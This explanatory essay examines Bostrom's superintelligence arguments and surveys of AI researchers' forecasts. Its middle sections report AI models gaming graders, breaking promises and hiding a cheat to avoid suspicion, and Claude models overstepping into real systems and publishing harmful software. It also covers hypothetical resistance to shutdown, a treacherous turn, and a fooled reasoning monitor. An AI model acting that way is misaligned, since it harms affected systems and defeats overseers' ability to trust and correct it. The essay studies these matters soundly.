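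*Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on the book, notes that Bostrom never defines "final goal" and assumes that goals can be stable and override everything else. People rarely have such goals. Bostrom observes that human goals change, for example when someone decides to have a child and comes to value new things.

### Would real intelligence include good sense?

Pinker thinks the paperclip story refutes itself. It requires designers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The machine must also be able to rearrange matter, yet make elementary mistakes about what people meant. He argues that balancing conflicting goals and interpreting a speaker's intentions "is intelligence", rather than an extra that engineers might forget to add.

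He is right that a superintelligence would understand the instruction, but a swindler also understands what his victim wants. The paperclip maker could know that the manufacturer never meant it to convert cities into paperclips, and this knowledge wouldn't change its goal, which is only to make paperclips. Skill at balancing goals doesn't help either unless human welfare is one of the goals.

Pinker makes the same point himself in reply to people who expect robots to crave power. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes, which is close to the orthogonality thesis. By that reasoning, intelligence does not bring a desire to be considerate any more than it brings a desire to dominate.

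His objection succeeds against crude versions of the story in which the machine misreads an order. The leading models of 2026 rarely take requests too literally. But a system that understands what people want may still not act on it.

### Why most goals favour the same means

The third link comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is unplugged, so being unplugged is very bad by its own standards. It will try to prevent that, and will also try to obtain more computing power, without anyone having programmed it to do either.

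He first argued that such systems would develop consistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending money on every trip and ending up no better off. A system that can examine its own design has a reason to remove such flaws. It would then behave as if it were maximising a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome by how desirable it is. It would also protect this function, for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill in the example from Yudkowsky's institute.

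Bostrom adopted the idea under the name "instrumental convergence". He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have no urge to file a tax return, but doing so helps with almost any plan. He discusses five means that would be useful for a wide range of goals, and the paperclip maker has a reason to seek each of them:

- **Survival.** If it stays in operation, it can make more paperclips.
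- **Unchanged goals.** If its owners made it value staplers instead, it would stop making paperclips.
- **Better thinking.** A more intelligent planner finds more ways to make them.
- **Better technology.** Improved machines get more paperclips out of each tonne of steel.
- **More resources.** Every further tonne of metal and unit of energy can become paperclips.

People appear in this list only as obstacles and materials. They might switch the machine off, and they use land, energy and metal that it could use. The argument therefore does not assume that the machine feels hatred or malice.

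A modest goal may not be enough to prevent the problem. Suppose the AI's goal is to make only 32 paperclips, and it is 99% sure that it has made them correctly. If each inspection halves the remaining doubt, the first raises its confidence by half a percentage point, the second by a quarter, and so on. An AI that ignores effort would keep inspecting, and acquiring equipment for inspections, forever. But if it considers an inspection worth the effort only when it adds at least a hundredth of a percentage point, it will stop after six. Bostrom acknowledges that his example depends on the AI ignoring effort. Designers could therefore avoid the danger by limiting both the goal and the effort, provided the AI measures effort as they would.

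The thesis describes tendencies that particular circumstances can outweigh, and he lists some exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust its promises, and one that can rely on expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. An animal's need for intelligence can also fall, as with the sea squirt, which digests part of its brain after its larva finds a rock to live on.

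### The objection that machines lack our drives

Zador and LeCun accept that intelligence and goals are separate, and conclude that there is little to fear. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct and, in some species, rewarded dominance, but AI systems never went through this process. Female Asian elephants are intelligent and live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while males fight over mates, so Zador and LeCun suspect that testosterone, rather than intelligence, drives dominance. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, similarly accuses pessimists of projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto machines. *The Selfish Machine* describes how this argument weakens the gorilla comparison, since natural selection shaped both gorillas and the humans who displaced them.

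If Omohundro is right, however, a machine needs no such instinct. In a 2019 online discussion, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point with a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, but the robot can first press a button that disables the person.

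Suppose fetching the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and p is the chance that the person switches it off first. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected value is 1 − p. If it disables the person and loses nothing by doing so, it gets 1. So it disables the person whenever p is above zero, even if p is one in a million.

Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because others would retaliate. If q is the chance that an attack leads to the robot's destruction, the robot's expected payoff from attacking is 1 − q, so it should attack only when q is smaller than p. At p = 1% and q = 5%, it leaves the person alone. This is a good reason to expect restraint from a weak machine, but q falls as the machine becomes more powerful, so the restraint would disappear in the case that worried Bostrom.

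LeCun proposed putting safeguards into the objective. If the robot loses h points for disabling a person, it won't do so when h is larger than p, and the designers can make h as large as they like. He compared leaving out such terms to building cars without brakes, and asked why anyone would be so stupid.

The calculation supports him for every harm the designers have thought of. But a robot with a penalty for disabling people might lock the door instead. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot could peacefully put a force field around its off switch, and Russell answered that this was also something to avoid. Omohundro had similarly said that an intelligent system would treat barriers as problems to solve.

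Russell also argued that competent companies do choose bad objectives. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, used to maximise clicks but later stopped. Russell saw this as proof that people put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions. The same case is equally an example of people noticing a mistake and correcting it, which was LeCun's point. But the dispute is about systems that might resist correction, which Facebook's had no way to do.

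The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but that Russell was not. A 0.1% risk to eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, so the two sides could agree about the odds and still disagree about how much safety work they justify.

Another version of the objection denies that AI systems have goals. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks that almost all takeover scenarios tacitly assume that an AI will be an agent with unified goals or drives. He thinks language models only appear to deceive, just as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to feel it. Chess programs fit his view, since they search only for moves on the board and their off switch is not part of that search, but Omohundro's argument applies to systems that can model their surroundings and act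 on them. Whether such a system has real desires makes little difference to the people affected, but it matters a lot whether it pursues one aim consistently across many situations.

### The treacherous turn

Even if a machine had dangerous goals, people might expect to find out in time. Pinker wrote in 2015 that AI was progressing so slowly that there would be plenty of time for feedback, "with humans wielding the screwdriver at every stage".

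*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from the book, describes how an AI that seemed safe could turn out to be dangerous. In his scenario, driverless vehicles and military robots occasionally cause accidents through errors of judgement. More intelligent systems make fewer errors, so people conclude from experience that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a very advanced AI in isolation, and release it because it behaves well. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating and remakes the world according to its own goals. Bostrom calls this change the treacherous turn.

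The paperclip maker would have a reason to behave this way. While its owners can still shut it down, obeying them produces more paperclips than rebelling. An AI with good goals would obey too, so both pass the same tests.

Passing a test might then be only weak evidence that an AI has good goals. Suppose an AI is equally likely to have good or bad goals, and that one with good goals always passes. If one with bad goals passes only 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability of good goals from 50% to 91%. If one with bad goals recognises tests and passes 95% of the time, a pass raises the probability only to 51%. A hundred similar tests might add almost nothing, because an AI that recognises one would probably recognise them all.

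An AI can make this turn without having planned it from the beginning. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do so only by being helpful and making money. Later it works out that it could achieve the same goal more reliably by implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

Critics can reply that a machine with bad goals might not be able to wait. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of seizing control today and would have a 90% chance in two years. If there is a 50% chance that its owners will replace it before then, waiting gives it a 45% chance, so it should wait. But if it is 99.5% sure to be replaced, waiting gives it less than half a percent, so it should act now, though it will almost certainly fail. AI companies replace their models often, so we might see clumsy early attempts that serve as warnings. Bostrom anticipated part of this reply, noting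 that an AI that expects its successors to have the same goals may not mind being replaced, and might even help them by failing in a reassuring way.

A system also has to become good at hiding things before anyone catches it, and early systems are likely to hide things badly. Developers can learn from those failures if they look for them, but training a model to stop getting caught could make it better at hiding.

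### How reviewers received the book

Many reviewers took the book seriously but were uneasy about how much of it was conjecture. *The Economist* complained that Bostrom had to spend much of it on "speculations built upon plausible conjecture", yet found it valuable because a second intelligent species would matter so much. The *Guardian*'s reviewer pointed out that existing machines were intelligent only in a limited sense and that similar expectations had failed in the 1960s, but advised against dismissing the possibility. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) found the book "much more akin to science fiction" than to technical or philosophical analysis.

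Wilks is unfair about the philosophy, because Bostrom's central claims are arguments with stated conditions. He has a better case about the technology, because Bostrom wrote largely about an agent with a definite final goal, and deep learning has since produced a different kind of system. If these systems have goals, nobody wrote them, and researchers have to discover them by experiment.

### An experiment on what models aim at

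AI companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Companies hope the model will learn to do what users want, but it might instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

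Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy read that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and compared the results:

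gap = R(grader for, users against) − R(grader against, users for)

R is the share of answers that use the style. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The styles were trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither was better.

Telling a model in its instructions what the grader prefers would not have worked, because models can recognise such a statement as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 chose the users' style for that reason. The researchers also had to make the grader's preference conflict with someone else's. In early trials, one model read only that European law favoured a style, concluded that OpenAI's leaders must support the law, and adopted the style to please them.

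To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model was trained to please, although the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers then examined four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader. There was little change in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

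The clearest results concern honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The invented documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
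|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

When the model believed that the grader rewards finishing, its odds of breaking a promise about doubled in the early snapshot and rose nearly 70-fold in the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

This is direct evidence about the fourth link, in which a system's aims differ from those its developers intended. It also supports Bostrom's view that good behaviour can be weak evidence of good goals, since a tester who saw only the 9% would think the late snapshot fairly honest. And it helps to answer Pinker's objection about good sense. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the model understood what the company's leaders wanted, recalling that they treat any broken promise as a failure, but it then reasoned about what the grader would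 reward and broke the promise.

LeCun proposed training machines to behave well. Højmark and colleagues suspect that such training may only teach a reward-seeking model what graders reward in particular settings. Omohundro described a related failure in which a chess robot increases its internal count of victories without playing. He thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the outside world, but developers who train with graders have no direct way to do that.

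The results are limited because the snapshots were not the version of o3 that OpenAI released, and the rise was smaller and less certain on two of the four main sets of tasks. The researchers treat reward-seeking as something a model does in a given setting, so they have not found the single overriding goal that Bostrom described and Boudry doubts. Their method also cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. Bostrom's treacherous turn requires the second kind of model, or one that finds a way to control the reward itself.

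### Models that entered real systems

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which the models had to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first described three incidents in July, when the company thought the models had probably mistaken the real internet for a simulation. Anthropic revised this view in an alignment assessment in September. Its investigators restarted runs from chosen points, changed the evidence shown to the model and watched whether its behaviour changed. They found that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that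 justified continuing, and that they were reckless, meaning willing to do harm to complete a task.

The investigators worried most about Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. It repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. But when the investigators showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Stronger hints that the environment was real made the model mention possible harm more often but didn't change its behaviour much. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model that Anthropic uses for research stopped once it realised that its target was real, but it usually continued when the investigators reran the episode.

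These incidents are relevant to instrumental convergence. Mythos 5 looked for money and other people's access credentials because they would help with its task, though nobody had told it to look for them. It did not need an evolved drive to do so. Still, the test had asked it to break into a computer, and seeking access is part of that job. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between models and no attempt to hide what they had done. The assessment therefore shows models seeking some of the means on Bostrom's list, but not trying to preserve themselves or protect their goals.

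Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed problems this serious because nobody had tried an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. That is a more ordinary reason than a treacherous turn. Højmark and colleagues mention another Anthropic case that comes closer to concealment. A model obtained the correct answers without permission and submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Hiding a cheat on a single task is far from hiding a plan to take over, but critics of the treacherous turn would expect to see clumsy early attempts of this kind.

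People found the incidents and responded to them, which supports Pinker. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 episode, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But discovery was slow, and Anthropic didn't find one January incident until August. The improvement is also hard to interpret, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the situation was simulated, and this time they were right. Bostrom's story includes the same trend, in which smarter systems behave more safely. If every improvement counted as possible deception, no evidence could count against him. Methods such as Højmark's are therefore important, because they would give different results for a good model and one that only looks good.

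LeCun had also claimed that a machine built only to stop a dangerous one would win every time, given similar computing power. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour in the company's tests. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. Specialised defenders are clearly useful, but LeCun's claim that they would always win is too strong.

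Neither study tests the first link. The models gained access to a few organisations, which is very far from a decisive strategic advantage, and no experiment so far shows whether greater intelligence would give them one. The evidence also does not show whether training tends to produce systems with one lasting goal. Bostrom had imagined an AI whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis and which turns the whole Earth into computers to do so. The proof that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 evidently did not require such a single-minded agent, although companies are now training their models to pursue longer tasks with less supervision.

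## The survey dispute of 2016: what AI researchers believed

In 2016, people outside the field who wanted to know whether AI researchers thought superintelligence would be dangerous got two opposite answers. Oren Etzioni, who had been on the AAAI panel of 2009, polled leading researchers and concluded that few of them saw a threat. Stuart Russell, who had answered the poll, replied that Etzioni had misread it.

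### The survey behind Bostrom's book

Bostrom had gathered opinions for his book with the philosopher Vincent Müller. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that they sent a short questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They asked about a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and avoided familiar terms such as "artificial general intelligence" because these might have put some people off.

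The median respondent gave such a machine a 10% chance of existing by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The median estimate was a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every person in most professions within two years of its arrival, and a 75% chance within thirty. On average, respondents put the chance of a bad long-run outcome for humanity at 31%, including 18% for "existential catastrophe".

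| Group | Replies | Even chance of human-level AI by | Superintelligence within 30 years after that | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 35% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 19% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 21% |
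| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 75% | 31% |

The overall figures depend heavily on the two conference groups, which supplied about two thirds of the replies. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted those conferences, and people who attend a meeting on AGI presumably think that AGI is possible and important. The most-cited authors, who are closer to the mainstream of the field, gave later dates and put the chance of existential catastrophe at only 8%, though just 29 of them replied.

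Some people refused to answer because they rejected the subject. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who had attacked AI in 1965, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". If many sceptics did the same, the survey would make researchers seem to expect human-level AI sooner than they did. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Two of the three came from most-cited authors, who gave earlier dates than their colleagues, but three answers are too few to show whether the missing replies skewed the results.

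They also collected results from older polls. At a 2006 conference, 50 of 123 participants said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 said it would take more than fifty years. In a 1972 poll, computer scientists rated the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. About half of those who answered the question called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it "substantial". So some researchers were worried long before Bostrom wrote his book, although few said so in public.

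### Etzioni's poll

In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous poll on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers whom it has honoured for sustained contributions to AI. The poll had a single question. It quoted the definition of superintelligence that Bostrom had published in 1998 and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results for the 80 fellows who replied, a response rate of 41%:

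| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the poll in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under the headline that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that standard, 92.5% of the fellows expected no superintelligence in the foreseeable future, and he inferred that they saw no threat. He also complained that Bostrom had relied on surveys for his dates, and that pessimists often ignore benefits of AI such as fewer medical errors and car accidents.

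This poll was a better sample of mainstream opinion than the earlier one. It had nearly three times as many replies as Müller and Bostrom received from the most-cited authors, the fellows had no special connection with Bostrom, and it asked about superintelligence directly. But the fellows' view that superintelligence was far off was weak support for the conclusion that it posed no threat.

### Dafoe and Russell's reply

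Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but nothing about danger. Bostrom had written that his argument did not assume a breakthrough was near, and he thought the surveys in his own book gave too little weight to late dates.

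Russell himself had chosen "more than 25 years". By Etzioni's reasoning, that made him one of the experts who saw no threat, although he had been warning about it in public. Dafoe and Russell compared this reasoning to ignoring climate change because its worst effects are decades away. They added that the same data could have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

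The poll also let each fellow choose only one period. Someone who gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving within 25 years, a 60% chance of arriving later and a 10% chance of never arriving would have chosen "more than 25 years". The zero in the first row therefore means that nobody considered the next ten years the most likely period, though some may still have thought such an early arrival possible.

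Dafoe and Russell cited Müller and Bostrom's survey as evidence about danger. More than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15% chance to an outcome that was "on balance bad" or worse. This is evidence of concern, but it is weaker than it sounds, because it comes from 29 people and a respondent could have been thinking of mass unemployment rather than human extinction.

They also made a smaller mistake about history when they wrote that, to their knowledge, none of the earlier figures who had warned about AI, including Good, had ever said superintelligence was imminent. In 1962 Good had guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is a good reason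 to be wary of eminent sceptics, though the early history of AI has as many examples of eminent optimists being wrong.

Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He was glad both sides agreed that claims about AI risk should rest on data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not defend the inference that distant dates for superintelligence meant safety, and wrote that "time will tell" about the remaining differences. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, noted that Dafoe and Russell's detailed comparison had found the results of the two surveys similar; the dispute was over how to interpret them.

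The ten-year period in Etzioni's poll ended in March 2026 without a superintelligence, as all 80 fellows had expected. The 25-year period runs until 2041.

### Surveys that asked about both dates and danger

Another survey from 2016 allows a direct test of Etzioni's inference. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, ran it with Dafoe and others. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had presented at major machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately how good or bad the long-run result would be. The combined forecast gave an even chance of such machines by 2061. Although that date was 45 years away, the median researcher gave a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction.

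The blog Slate Star Codex, whose author disclosed that he was in a relationship with Grace, examined the answers in 2017. The survey summarised Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI may deliver what people ask for rather than what they want. Seventy per cent of researchers thought this was at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought working on it then was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Many researchers apparently believed that the danger was real but could wait, which is different from believing that there was no threat. Etzioni could have used his poll to defend the view that the danger could wait, since dates matter when people decide what to work on first.

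Grace repeated the survey with 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), compare the three waves:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can take over every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
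| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The forecast date by which AI could do every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by thirteen years in a little over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not change, and the average fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner without becoming more afraid of it, which is further evidence that its timing and its danger are separate questions.

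Their view of what would happen after human-level AI also changed little. In all three waves, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at every profession would follow within two years. The median chance that they would follow within thirty years was 50% in 2016 and 60% in the later waves. So the typical researcher thought a sudden takeoff was unlikely, but a slower transition to superintelligence was at least as likely as not.

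In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results of a fourth wave, from 2024, were still to come. The 2023 figures are therefore the latest in this series, and they predate most of the progress that led to the models of 2026.

### How wording changes the answers

The two rows of dates in the table should nearly agree, because machines that can do every task can also do every job. In 2023, however, the date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. The researchers who answered about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them think harder about the difficulties. In 2016 the gap in probabilities was even larger. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median chance of machines reaching the goal within twenty years was 10% for tasks and 0.01% for occupations.

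Researchers' forecasts also depend on whether they are asked for a year or a probability. In 2023, those who named the year in which the chance of human-level AI would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and her colleagues put each question to a random half of their sample, so a difference in opinion between the two groups can't explain the gap.

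Answers about extinction were inconsistent in a more basic way. One group gave a median 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group gave a median 10% chance that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable. Mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

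AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys discusses a 2023 experiment with a far larger effect. Respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in per cent. Grace replies that nobody has repeated this result, and that someone who meant a tiny fraction of 1% would have typed 0 or 1 rather than 5. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. These are fair reasons not to replace 5% with a millionth. But an estimate that can change this much with the answer format is a rough impression and shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

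UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries said in their own words what worried them most about AI. Only 3% put existential risk first, and the team concluded that researchers are not much concerned about it. The team made a mistake similar to Etzioni's, because a person's greatest worry doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is. Someone can think extinction 5% likely and still worry more about false information, which AI is already spreading. In Grace's 2023 survey, 86% of researchers thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

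### Who answers

About 15% of the people Grace contacted in 2023 took part. To keep worried researchers from dominating the sample, her team paid participants and sent a vague invitation that did not mention risk. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, both for the whole group and for researchers who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines.

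These checks make a large bias unlikely, but a small one would be enough to change the headline figure. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of the researchers who didn't respond would have said the same, the true median for the field is below 5%. Even then, the 58% represents more than 1,500 published AI researchers.

Who is invited to take a survey also matters. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that the survey left out the conferences devoted to AI and ethics. A self-selected audience can give very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a debate at Harvard answered an adapted version of Grace's extinction question. Their median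 before the event was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median.

Forecasting specialists tend to be less worried than AI experts. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 0.38%. Most superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament about world events, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Their record is on questions that resolve within months or a few years, so it is uncertain how well they can predict events as far off as 2100.

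### Forecasts in 2026

The most careful recent survey comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which questions a fixed panel of experts and superforecasters several times a year. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI strictly. A commercial system must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

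The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Reports often drop the condition and present 2050 as the expected date, but the experts' forecasts imply only about a 40% chance (80% times 50%) of AGI in this sense by then.

Other forecasts in 2026 sound much bolder, partly because they concern easier milestones. In August Anthropic asked its own staff and American adults whether AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and in October it published the surveys as "The AI expectations gap". In November DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50% and gave 65% as a provisional figure, according to a report on Digg. Legg uses the term for a system that can do the kinds of thinking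 a typical person can do.

| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2047 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Anthropic staff, 2026 | AI is capable of a Nobel-level discovery | 91% expect it by 2030 |
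| US adults, 2026 | The same | 39% expect it by 2030 |
| Shane Legg, 2026 | AI can do the thinking a typical person can | 65% before 2028 |

None of these milestones is superintelligence. A Nobel-level discovery doesn't even require AGI, since two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a narrow system. Legg's milestone is much lower than the expert panel's, because the typical person would not beat a 90th-percentile lawyer at law. Someone could expect minimal AGI in 2027 and the panel's AGI in 2050 without contradiction, although progress from one to the other would have to be slow.

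Still, the choice of milestone doesn't explain the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public, because both groups answered the same question and largely agreed about what AI could already do. Staff see models before release, which is a good reason to give their view some weight. But they also chose to work at a company built on the expectation of powerful AI, and many own part of it.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. On average, experts put the chance that it would be comparable to electricity at 35%, to agriculture at 24%, and to the rise of humans at 11%. Among experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42% of the public.

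Researchers' opinions about how fast AI should advance have also changed. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain.

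In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatures show that the concern exists inside the companies, but not what share of the staff agrees.

Most Americans also want more caution. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55% to 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions differed here too, which may explain much of the range. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

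### What opinions can show about an event without precedent

Grace gives two good reasons for collecting guesses that she considers unreliable, and neither requires the numbers to be accurate. First, people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and a survey can disprove that. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than those of whoever is making the decision.

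We can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rains on days given a 70% chance of rain. We have no similar record for superintelligence, and we would learn little even from the outcome. Suppose we think the true risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%. If superintelligence arrives and no catastrophe follows, the probability that 5% was right falls only from 50% to about 49%.

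A large sample doesn't solve this problem, because averaging thousands of answers removes errors that differ from person to person but leaves any error the whole field shares. In 2016 researchers thought machines were almost fifty years from doing original high-level mathematical research, but AI systems were contributing to it within about ten. In November 2026, as Williams reported, Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The field has also been too optimistic, since in later surveys researchers pushed back their dates for 15 of the 18 tasks Grace had asked about in 2016.

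Short-term forecasts offer a partial check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found in late 2025 that AI had exceeded most panellists' near-term expectations on benchmarks. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a model at 3.1 hours.

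Accurate predictions of next year's AI progress don't show who is right about the long run. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and the two groups predicted the progress of 2025 about equally well. Both groups expected similar benchmark results but disagreed about what would follow from them.

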